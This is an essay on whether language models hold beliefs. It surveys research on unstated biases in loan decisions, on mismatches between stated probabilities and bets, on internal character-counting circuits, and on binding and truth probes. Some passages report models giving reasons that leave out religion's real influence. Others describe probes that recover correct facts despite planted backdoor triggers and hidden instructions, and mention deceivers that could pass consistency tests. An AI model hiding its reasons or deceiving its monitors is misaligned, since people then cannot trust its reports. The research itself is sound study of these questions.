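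They tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions, and found at least one such influence in every model. The shifts ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Those involving gender favoured women, and those involving race favoured minority applicants. They also compared a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with an ordinary model from the same family on the loan task. Both had the same number of unmentioned influences, so training in long reasoning had not reduced the number.

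In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model's stated reason for rejecting one version was that the applicant's debt was too high relative to income. It approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of roughly 90 decisions. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the two versions received different decisions.

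This omission is not evidence of a state that falls short of belief. The application gives the applicant's religion in a sentence that the model can read. The model cited religion in about one in eight of the flipped cases, and the other six models cited it often enough that the researchers dropped the feature for them. The content is therefore a proposition that models of this kind can report. The model usually fails to report the influence of that content, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students remembered the word pairs but did not give them as reasons. The experimenters also never asked the model whether religion had affected its decision, so the result does not show that it was unable to report this.

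A model can also mention a feature and still misdescribe its influence. GPT-4.1 mentioned one feature related to race in 6 percent of its responses to the original cases, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5 percent. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background but called it irrelevant. The 30 percent rule counts such a remark as a mention, so it can exclude a feature that did influence the decision even though the model called it irrelevant.

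Other features in the experiment are more like the character count. Two of Google's Gemma models approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally, although the applications contained no statement that their style was formal. A model could respond to the degree of formality without judging that the application is formal, or it could make that judgment without stating it. A direct question about the style would help distinguish these possibilities, but the experiment did not include one.

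The method has limits even as a search for influences. A rewritten application may differ in more than the intended feature, and a quality check removed 42 percent of the candidate features for this reason. The search also finds only influences that the first model suggests. But when the researchers planted hidden biases in a model's instructions, the method detected 85 percent of them.

### Views on which behaviour settles belief

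On some accounts of belief, such as superficialism, a system's internal workings matter only through what they lead it to do. Schwitzgebel illustrates superficialism with an alien whose internal organisation is as different from ours as possible. The alien recoils when it sees plaid dungarees, refuses to buy them and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Schwitzgebel expects most people to say that it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. If we used a different word for the alien's state, we would soon need a third word for what the alien and a human believer have in common. The third word would be the useful one, because we ask what others believe in order to know what they will do, feel and infer.

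Schwitzgebel includes feelings in the pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief, so a system with no conscious experience could be at best an in-between case of a believer. For AI systems he therefore introduces "belief\*", which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it when relevant, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and draws the obvious consequences. These dispositions must also be fairly stable unless new evidence comes in.

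Schwitzgebel thought that the models of March 2025 might meet this standard for well-known facts, such as the capital of France, but not for many others. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then, in the same reply, cobalt. A character count that guides line breaks but never affects the model's answers fails the condition about direct questions, and probably most of the others. A superficialist can therefore say, without looking at how the model stores the count, that the model does not believe\* the line holds 42 characters.

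According to interpretationism, another view of this kind, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them (Goldstein and Lederman 2025, quoted in Smolin and Wilder 2026, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*). We have to attribute beliefs and desires together, because taking an umbrella is a sign of expecting rain only in someone who wants to stay dry. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that Goldstein and Lederman apply the view to language models by supposing that a model in a conversation wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also to achieve any goals in its instructions.

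The usual objection to interpretationism is that it attributes mental states too readily. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* notes that we can explain a robot vacuum's movements by saying that it wants to clean the flat, and Deep Blue's chess moves by saying that it knows how to play. These explanations fit the behaviour but may not describe anything inside the machine. Chalmers responds with "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour fits the interpretation, whether or not it has real beliefs. DeVita finds the resulting explanations hollow and prefers to describe a model's states as relations between a query, a store of information and an output. For the state closest to belief, DeVita adds an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. But that estimate functions much like a degree of belief, so the proposal may mostly rename beliefs rather than avoid them.

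Interpretationists have a better reply: they can raise the standard for a good prediction. A rule such as "turn after hitting a wall" predicts a robot vacuum's path as well as attributing desires to it does, so the desires add nothing. Attributing beliefs to a system would have to help us predict what it does in new situations where no such simple rule is available. Experiments can test whether it does so for language models.

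### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder designed an experiment to test whether a single number, z, could account for all of a model's answers and decisions about a particular uncertain fact. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief in that fact, on a scale from 0 to 1. They do not observe z directly but estimate it from the model's answers.

The facts came from three domains, with 500 cases in each. In one, the model received a short profile of a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. In another, it received the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it received a description of a social science survey experiment and had to identify which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

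For each case, the model answered sixteen questions. Three asked how likely the fact was: as a number, on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between ranges. The other thirteen asked for decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve presented four different thresholds in three ways each. For a threshold of one third, the model might have to

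- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 percent,
- decide whether to screen when missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one, or
- accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

These are the same decision for anyone who wants the best average result. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 2p − (1 − p) is at least zero, or when p is at least one third.

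A flexible enough set of rules could make one number fit any behaviour at all, and the test would then be empty. Smolin and Wilder therefore allowed only very simple rules. For a decision *a*, where a = 1 means yes, the main rule is

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z).

The logit of a probability z is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(z / (1 − z)). It is zero at one half, positive above it and negative below. The slope β is always positive, so a higher degree of belief makes a yes more likely. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β.

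Suppose β = 2 and α = 1.386. Then −α/β is −0.693, which is the logit of one third, so the decision threshold is one third. At z = 0.5, the logit of z is zero, so the logit of a yes is α, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80. At z = 0.2, the probability of a yes falls to 0.20. A larger β makes the switch from no to yes sharper. With β = 10 and the same threshold, a model with z = 0.5 would say yes about 99.9 percent of the time.

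The model's numerical answer sets the scale. This answer varies around z, so the rules treat a stated probability as a noisy measurement of the belief.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the rules to some of the cases, then tested them on cases they had held back. They estimated z from the model's three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the most capable of the nine models they tested, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models scored much lower, though their decisions still tended to follow z loosely.

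The estimates also carried over to new situations. Smolin and Wilder fitted the rules on two domains and two of the three ways of presenting a threshold, then predicted decisions in the remaining domain and presentation. These predictions were still highly accurate for the strongest models. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing more complicated rules, made almost no difference.

In practice, researchers may not need sixteen questions. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For weaker models, it recovered much less. The weaker models were also sensitive to how a decision was presented, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model.

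These results partly answer the objection that interpretationism attributes beliefs too freely. The weakest models did poorly, so the test excludes some systems. The belief it finds in strong models also has some inferential integration, because the model combines its estimate with costs, payoffs and thresholds given in the prompt. This role is wider than placing line breaks, but still narrow by Stich's standard, since every question concerns a decision about the same fact.

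The prompts also told the model to write out its reasoning before answering. It could have written "about 30 percent" each time and then compared that estimate with the threshold. If so, the sixteen answers agree because the model reaches similar written estimates in separate conversations, and the hidden number summarises what those texts have in common. This would matter a good deal to someone who wants to know which internal state is the belief, but it need not matter to an interpretationist, since the predictions are just as good.

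### When stated probabilities and actions conflict

Other experiments have found that models act against their stated beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were. They then told each model the odds in a prediction market and asked it to bet. No model, in any condition, bet more than 79 percent of the time on the side that its stated confidence favoured, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Most of the models had bet sensibly on a fair coin, so they understood the task.

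Treating the market odds as evidence could explain why a model makes small bets or none, but not why it bets in the opposite direction from its own estimate. Suppose that a model gives an event a 60 percent chance and is then told that the market gives it 40 percent. It could reasonably lower its estimate to 50 percent. That is still above the market's figure, so it should still bet that the event will happen, only with less money.

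When Pal and colleagues changed the rule for valuing winnings, the models' choices of side correlated at around 90 percent with their earlier choices. The bets were therefore guided by something stable that the models' stated confidence did not capture.

The same models did somewhat better in two other tests. In the first, they could use a search tool that always gave the right answer. Most used it more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate. In the second, a user told them their answer was wrong, and they were somewhat more likely to change an uncertain answer than a confident one. Models whose stated confidence matched their accuracy were hardly more consistent in what they did than the other models.

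*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models decline to answer when mistakes carry a heavy penalty. The models' stated confidence was informative enough to support a good policy for when to decline, but they mostly kept answering. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models made roughly rational choices about which tasks to take on, given their own overconfident estimates of success. How well a model acts on its stated beliefs therefore seems to depend on both the model and the kind of decision.

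Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a stricter test that makes no assumption about what the model wants. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, and in a separate conversation asked it to diagnose the patient or decline to. If the stated probability expresses everything the model's decision draws on, the decision should reveal nothing further about whether the patient is really ill. In symbols,

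a ⊥ θ | p,

which means that once we know the stated probability p, the action a tells us nothing more about the true condition θ. If it does tell us more, the model in some sense knows more than it said.

Yamin and colleagues tested four versions of models on four medical datasets, and all sixteen combinations failed. The failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5 or 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. The models' choices usually moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception.

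Ordinary noise could produce this result even if the model has no hidden knowledge that it cannot report. Suppose that a model's decisions follow an underlying estimate of 30 percent, but the figure it states is sometimes 20 and sometimes 40. The decisions then carry information that is missing from the stated figure. Smolin and Wilder's findings support this explanation. When they replaced the single stated probability with z, which they had estimated from all the answers, a strong model's decisions added very little information about the true outcome.

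Models also break the rules of probability. Suppose half of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 30 percent chance of disease and non-smokers 10 percent. Its estimate for a patient from this group whose smoking status it doesn't know should then be 20 percent. Yamin and colleagues found that models often missed such averages by much more than a simple statistical method did. The models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this one.

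Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, studied how models change their probabilities when they receive evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the correct change from a given starting probability. Some ways of presenting the evidence led to changes very close to the correct one, while others seemed to trigger a learned rule of thumb, but the rules of thumb often led to better performance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' initial probabilities describe the world incorrectly, so exact reasoning from them gives poor results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that the updates of larger and more capable models came closer to those the theorem prescribes.

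None of these failures alone rules out belief. People also contradict themselves, bet badly and misjudge probabilities, yet we still credit them with beliefs. The betting results count most strongly against belief, because if a model regularly acts contrary to a supposed belief, that state lacks much of the role that defines belief. Most of the models in that experiment are weaker than the best that Smolin and Wilder tested. Greater capability may have closed part of the gap, but it is unlikely to have closed all of it, since Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

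### Whose belief it would be

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models mostly followed the rules of probability within one conversation, but the beliefs that researchers elicited in separate conversations often broke them. If each conversation has its own believer, these violations are disagreements between believers, not inconsistencies within one.

Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates for the subject that would have a model's beliefs:

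| Candidate | What it is | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The architecture and weights, which stay the same in every conversation | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | The hardware that runs the model | One conversation can pass through several data centres, and one chip can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on any hardware | Its character can change completely partway through |
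| Thread | The whole conversation, even if the service switches to another model | The new model has to rebuild its internal states from the text |
| Persona in one conversation | The part of a conversation in which one stable character is active | A new character would begin with access to the old one's states |
| Persona across conversations | The mechanisms in a model that produce a certain character whenever it is active | The conversations in which it appears share no activations |

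Smolin and Wilder made part of this question measurable. They asked a model to reason in writing about a case, without asking for a number. They did this five times, producing five different chains of thought, and from the end of each one they asked five separate times for a probability. If the model's belief depended only on the weights and the case, the probabilities should not depend on which chain of thought the model was continuing.

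Smolin and Wilder found that, across 30 cases in each domain, the chain of thought typically accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities that a model gave for the same case. Answers from one branch usually predicted decisions in that branch better than answers from another branch did, though even another branch's answers were typically better than chance. The weights seem to give every conversation a similar starting point, and the model's view then develops differently in each one. Smolin and Wilder tested only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, so the chain of thought's share of the variation could be different in others.

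The text of a conversation may not contain everything the model carries forward. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that too little connects one step of a model's processing to the next for any lasting subject to exist, since only the transcript and the weights persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that models also draw on stored activations from earlier words. For example, Claude was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming line. An internal feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word of the new line, and it shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. If the service had switched to another model after "His hunger", the new model would have received those two words but not the plan, and might have finished with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin think this favours the virtual instance over the thread.

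They also take personas seriously. They define a persona as a stable character that a model can return to, with its own fairly coherent beliefs and values, such as the helpful assistant that developers train. In one of their experiments, a long conversation had led a model to speak as if it were a conscious being. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then shifted the stored activations from its earlier replies towards the assistant persona, without changing the text. After this change, the model called itself a language model all ten times.

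If personas are the believers, a single conversation could contain two of them in succession, with different beliefs about the same facts. Beckmann and Butlin do not claim to have settled this. They note that a person can survive a drastic change of personality, as Phineas Gage did after an iron rod went through his brain. Someone who thinks the virtual instance is the believer can likewise say that it survives a change of character. Playing a part also differs from adopting a persona. A model that imitates Charles Darwin seems to keep most of its usual internal representations of what is true, whereas a deeper change of persona can alter them.

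Different states may belong to different parts of the system. The loan decisions came from thousands of separate responses, so the tendency to favour minority religions belongs to something those responses share, either the weights or the assistant persona that the weights produce. The character count changes with every word and exists only while the model is processing a particular text, so if it is a belief, it belongs to the virtual instance or to a persona within it. Its brevity would not be a reason to deny that it is a belief, since people also have beliefs that last only a moment.

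### What behaviour leaves open about structure

Even the best behavioural evidence for belief in language models is compatible with a state that has no propositional structure. Smolin and Wilder needed only one number per case, which a dial could provide. The proposition *this patient has kidney disease* came from the researchers' questions. A model might represent that proposition with some degree of confidence, or it might have a magnitude that rises with signs of illness and a learned ability to use it when asked about kidney disease. Either could produce the same sixteen answers.

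If a model could deny the proposition when asked, or reason from it in an unrelated task, that would be good evidence that the model has propositional structure somewhere, but the structure might not be in the state the researchers are studying. A model that can write out its reasoning could convert a magnitude into the sentence "the line holds about 42 characters" and use only the sentence for the rest of the task. A person does something similar when they judge a distance by eye and then do arithmetic with the estimate. Forbidding written reasoning would prevent the model from making this conversion in text, but it could still convert the magnitude between its layers, before it produces any text.

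Failure is hard to interpret too, since a state could have the right structure but be unable to affect performance on the task. Yamin and colleagues say that a model that passes their tests behaves, on those cases, like some rational agent with the stated belief, but that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

Unlike superficialists, representationalists cannot leave the question of structure open. Beckmann and Butlin explain that if a model uses a personal detail the user mentioned earlier, an interpretationist may be satisfied that something in the system formed a belief, but a representationalist will also look for an internal state with the right content and role.

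Researchers who study models' internal representations use "belief" in different senses. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) use the word for representations of concepts that emerge as a model processes its input. If a model is told that the capital of France is New York and then asked for the capital, the competing "beliefs" are representations of Paris and New York. These may well guide the answer, but a concept such as Paris is not a proposition.

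## What internal measurement shows about content and structure

A count of characters is easier to find inside a model than a belief about Paris, and Gurnee and colleagues traced one in unusual detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a passage wrapped at 50 characters, whose unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", holds 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model breaks the line first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model writes it on the same line.

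### How the model finds the margin

The model receives whole tokens rather than the letters it has to count. Training has encoded each token's length in the numbers that represent it, and the model adds up these lengths with attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head weights every earlier token and takes most of its information from the tokens with the largest weights.

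Five attention heads in the first layer roughly estimate the number of characters since the last line break. At the start of a line, each head gives nearly all its weight to that line break. After a certain number of tokens, which differs between heads, it begins to spread its weight over the tokens in between, so the weight left on the line break indicates how many tokens have passed. The head's output amounts to that number times four, the average length of a token in characters, with a correction if recent tokens were longer or shorter than average. Together, the five heads account for 93 percent of the variation in the true character count, and heads in the second layer raise the figure to 97 percent.

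When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a curve that twists through six dimensions, rather like a coil spring. The model therefore does not store the count as a single growing quantity. If the 150 points lay on a straight line, they would have to be either so close together that noise would blur them or spread over an enormous range. The curve avoids both problems. The model's precision falls as the count rises, as it does when people and animals judge numbers.

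The curve also lets the model compare the count with the width of the text. The line break at the end of each earlier line carries that line's length, on a second curve of similar shape, and certain heads rotate one curve against the other. A simplified version with circles shows why this works. Suppose that a count *i* sits at the angle θ*i* and a width *k* at the angle θ*k*. If a head turns the count forward by θε, the match between the two is

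cos(θ(i + ε − k)),

which is greatest when k = i + ε, so that exactly ε characters remain. The head then gives most weight to the earlier line break just before the margin, whatever the width of the text. If the count and the width were single numbers, multiplying them would give a result that only grows, with no peak to mark the margin. One head is not enough, because it may give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses several heads with different values of ε, and their sum tells these cases apart.

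By this stage the model has also predicted a likely next word. Its activations represent the length of that word, *j*, in directions almost perpendicular to those for the number of characters remaining on the line, *r*. The word fits if r − j is at least zero, and because the directions are nearly perpendicular, one flat boundary can separate the combinations of *r* and *j* that fit from those that don't. On real text, a boundary computed from average activations scored 0.91 at distinguishing places that need a line break from those that don't, where guessing would score 0.5.

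### Interventions and illusions

To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues erased the six dimensions that contain it. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the count directly. If *a* is the activation at the end of the unfinished line and μ₄₂ is the average activation for a count of 42, the altered activation is

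a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average for some other count *c*. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

Because they knew the mechanism, the researchers could also disrupt the model's predictions by changing the text instead of the activations. In files that record changes to computer code, "@@" can mark where a new line count should begin, and some of the counting heads give weight to it as they would to a line break. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminium, keeping the line the same length, these heads gave weight to it and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same position. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mainly symbols from code. Pairs that received more weight from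 the heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

The illusion also affected the model's answers when researchers asked it to compare the lengths of two lines. It judged a line containing "@@" to be shorter than it was, as if it had counted only the text after "@@". These errors suggest that something like the count can influence explicit answers as well as line breaks, though they do not show that it does so by the same route through the model. This matters for Stich's tests because a state that affects both has a wider role than one that only places line breaks. After measuring the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, people still see them as unequal but no longer believe that they are. A comparable test would tell the model that "@@" has no special meaning in this text, then check whether its answers and line breaks both become accurate or only one of them does.

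### The count in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same ability in models whose weights are public. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and recorded how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged. They then trained a linear probe at each layer to read the count. The last column gives the share of the variation in the true count that the best probe explained.

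| Model | Line breaks predicted | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 85% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 72% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (range for the Gemma-3 family) | 49% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for the GPT-2 family) | 36% |

The largest GPT-2 model did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone does not produce the skill. T-Tech thinks exposure to formatted text during training matters more. A probe's success at reading the count also doesn't show how well a model uses it. The count is slightly easier to read from the smaller of the two Pythia models, but the larger one places line breaks correctly almost twice as often. The averages in the stronger models also formed a coil, usually in slightly later layers than in Claude.

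T-Tech's measurements are correlational. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Erasing the three dimensions that contain most of the coil sharply increased the model's errors, while erasing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then trained the model to make its coil more regular, without rewarding it for correct line breaks, and its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

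However, when Todd and colleagues copied only the tidier coil into the original model, the error barely fell, from 13.5 characters to 12.9. Most of the improvement depended on something the training had changed outside the coil. The coil is therefore a necessary part of the mechanism for handling line length in Llama, but not all of it.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports a closely related mechanism in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers asked the model to write sentences of a set length that ended in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three heads in one layer tracked the distance to the end. When the researchers replaced the stored length with one from a request for a shorter sentence, the model moved towards ending its sentence at that length.

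The same heads were active near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cells in text tables and lines of haiku. In many of these cases nobody had stated the length, so the model had to infer it from earlier examples or the kind of text. It stored inferred and stated lengths in similar ways.

Stich thought that beliefs have hardly any inferential route into the early visual system. The countdown is more open, because reading the words "10-word sentence" can set its target. It is also more inferentially integrated than a mechanism used only for line breaks, because it serves many kinds of text. But in all these cases the model uses the length only to work out how much is left.

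### Perception, or something simpler?

Gurnee and colleagues describe the early layers of a language model as perceiving its input. For the count to qualify as perception on Burge's scheme, it would first have to be more than a registration, so the best explanation of it would have to refer to accuracy. The explanation of the "@@" illusion seems to do so. Restarting the count gives the right length in one setting and, on this explanation, the model errs because it applies the same rule in a setting where it doesn't. Vision scientists explain many errors about colour and size in this way. A critic could leave out accuracy and say only that "@@" draws weight away from the line break, which lowers the output. That explains the effect on this passage, but not why training would have produced heads that respond to "@@" at all.

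The character count still lacks one feature of perception, because the text of a line completely determines it. The width limit is a better candidate, since the passage about aluminium never states that the limit is 50 characters. The first line holds 49, and adding the next word, "the", would make 53, so the limit must lie between 49 and 52. The second line allows anything from 47 to 54. No line gives the exact limit, much as no single patch of light gives the colour of a mug. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the evidence from several lines. If the model's estimate remained stable across lines of different lengths, and went wrong in predictable ways when those lines were misleading, the model would have something close to a perceptual constancy.

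This case is easier to decide for philosophers who base representation on mirrored structure. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that a match between internal states and things outside is not enough, because such matches are everywhere. The system must also succeed because it exploits the match. The order of points on the coil matches the order of the counts, and the boundary heads depend on that order. By this standard the count represents length, although Burge could still disagree.

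None of this gives the count propositional structure. A fuel gauge shows how full a tank is, but no part of the dial stands for the tank, and the wiring determines which tank it measures. Similarly, the model's count is about the current line because of where in the text the model computes it. Researchers have found no separate element for *this line* to which the model attaches *holds 42 characters*. The count is at most one of Burge's pre-conceptual magnitudes.

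### How models keep facts about different things apart

A proposition such as *Greg is a nurse* has parts that must go together in the right way. Suppose that a model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." If it only had the concepts *Greg*, *Laura*, *nurse* and *physicist* active at once, it could not tell who does which job. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve this problem with tags. In simplified form, the activations for a name and for a job are

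f(name) + b_k and g(job) + c_k,

where *f* and *g* give the content, and b_k and c_k are tags that share a number *k* if the two belong together. To test this, the researchers exchanged the tags and left the content alone. The model then matched each name with the other person's attribute.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the tags mainly encode order, so that the first name goes with the first job and the second name with the second job. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that order worked well for items near the beginning or end of a list but became unreliable in the middle. For those middle items, the models also relied on the content of the paired item and on a more direct pointer to the answer.

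Models may do much of this work only when asked a question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* examines how a model follows what the characters in a story believe. The model tagged characters, objects and their states by order, and looked up the relevant combination when a question required it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports something similar for objects that move between boxes. The models tended to gather the relevant sentences and work out a box's contents when asked about it, rather than keep an up-to-date record of every box.

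This resembles the case of Hess's photographs, where Stich thought a question about the pupils would lead the men to form a new belief. A model that answers correctly about a box may likewise have formed the proposition only in response to the question. Before the question, it had the components of the proposition, stored so that they were easy to combine.

### Reading propositions from activations

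Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool that assembles such propositions itself. One set of probes looks for names, jobs and other attributes in the activation of each token. The tool then compares the tokens in the part of the activation space that holds the tags, where items that belong together are similar. If the tag for *Greg* matches the tag for *nurse*, it outputs

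WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple sentences with a fixed pattern. The probes also worked on the same information rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish, so they were not just detecting the pattern.

Feng and colleagues could still read the correct propositions from a model's activations in three settings where it gave wrong answers. In one, instructions hidden in the text misled the model. In another, training had planted a trigger for false answers, and in the third, the model relied on gender stereotypes. The model had apparently paired the right items but failed to use the pairing in its answer, so a reader who relied on the answer would have been wrong about what the model had registered.

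*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports another way to read such pairings. The part of the activation space it identifies kept its overall structure when the researchers shuffled the text or removed parts of it, so the pairing is less likely to be an accident of one way of telling the story.

### Binding and predication

A propositional probe's output looks like a proposition, but the model's own state may have less structure. The probe pairs two items, such as a person and *nurse*, based only on their matching tags. Its designers supplied the predicate *WorksAs*, because they used a fixed list of attributes and knew that *nurse* is a job. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* did not examine how the predicate affects the tags.

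Perception also binds properties to objects. Someone who sees a white mug next to a blue bowl sees the white as belonging to the mug, but on Burge's account this perception has only the form *that white mug*. The matching tags in a model could likewise amount to *that nurse Greg*, which picks someone out without predicating anything of him. So binding is necessary for predication, at least for propositions with several parts, but not sufficient.

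Negation would be a useful test. "Greg is not a nurse" mentions the same person and job as "Greg is a nurse", and the model has to connect them to understand either sentence. If the tags for "Greg" and "nurse" match in both sentences, they record which items are related, and some other state must distinguish the claim from its denial. The same goes for "Suppose that Greg is a nurse" and "Is Greg a nurse?".

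Roles are a step closer to sentence structure. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts, yet one can be true when the other is false. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) wrote groups of sentences that used active, passive and several other constructions to vary who did the treating independently of who came first. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. In all three, a linear probe on the full activations identified who had which role almost every time, even for pairs of people absent from its training data.

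Representing who does what to whom is not enough to make a state propositional by Burge's standard. *That doctor treating that nurse* assigns the roles correctly but is still a noun phrase, as is *the bear catching a fish*, an example from the dispute over Block's account of perception.

Dawlah and colleagues focused on a small part of the activations that other researchers had learned to translate into words. The probe was worse at finding roles when given only this part than when given a random part of the same size. This is a serious gap for safety monitoring, since a model's plan to deceive its user would look the same there as a user's plan to deceive the model. It also shows that the structure of a thought and the concepts in it can be in different places, so finding no structure in one part of a model doesn't show that the model has none.

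### Chalmers's thought log

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers argues that this kind of research should mainly try to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, which is how we mostly explain people. The central challenge he sets is "thought logging", which means recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. Each entry would give an attitude and its content, such as that the system judges that the line is full, wants the text to stay inside the margin, or thinks it 30 percent likely that a patient is ill.

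Existing methods supply parts of such a log. Methods that break activations into recurring features mostly find concepts but not how they are arranged. Propositional probes also recover an arrangement, but only within a fixed list of attributes. Other probes can test for a whole proposition, but only one that researchers have thought of in advance. The written chain of thought contains complete sentences, but these may not match the computation behind the answer.

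Propositional probes do not show whether a model believes the propositions they recover. WorksAs(Greg, nurse) might be something the model accepts, or only something it has read. A person reading a novel knows that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without believing that any such detective lives there. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, the text was the only source of information about Greg, so what the model accepted never differed from what it had read. To find belief, researchers need a state that distinguishes what the model takes to be true from what it merely reads, and truth probes are an attempt to find one.

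### How a truth probe works, and how early ones failed

Language models sometimes produce falsehoods with great conviction, and *still no lie detector for llms* describes the hope of getting round this by reading a model's beliefs directly from its internal states. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made an early attempt. They collected statements that were clearly true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Japan", ran each one through a model and saved an activation. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. In its simplest, linear form, such a probe computes

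p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where *h* is the activation, *p* is the probability that the statement is true, and training adjusts the numbers in *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The list *w* defines a direction in the activation space. Marks and Tegmark (2024) got a direction more simply, by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), their method did worse than an ordinary probe on a small Llama model but about as well on two larger ones.

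Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the early probes failed to generalise even to negations. A probe that recognises truth should accept "Paris is the capital of France" and reject "Paris is not the capital of France", but a probe that has learned whether *Paris* and *France* go together will accept both. The training data could not separate these two properties, because in plain affirmative statements the terms go together exactly when the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark also concluded that such probes may detect something that merely correlates with truth in their training examples.

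Later work by Bürger and colleagues (2024) suggests a more exact explanation. They found that truth occupies at least two directions in the models they studied. Apart from an average, the activation for a statement is roughly

τg + τsq,

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *s* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction *g* marks truth in general, while the effect of *q* reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two, so it learns their sum, g + q. If *g* and *q* are perpendicular, its score for a negated statement is τ(|g|² − |q|²). When *q* is the longer of the two, the probe gets negated statements backwards, although the model has a perfectly good general direction for truth. On this account, the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found was a failure of the probe and its training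 data, and it leaves open what the model represents.

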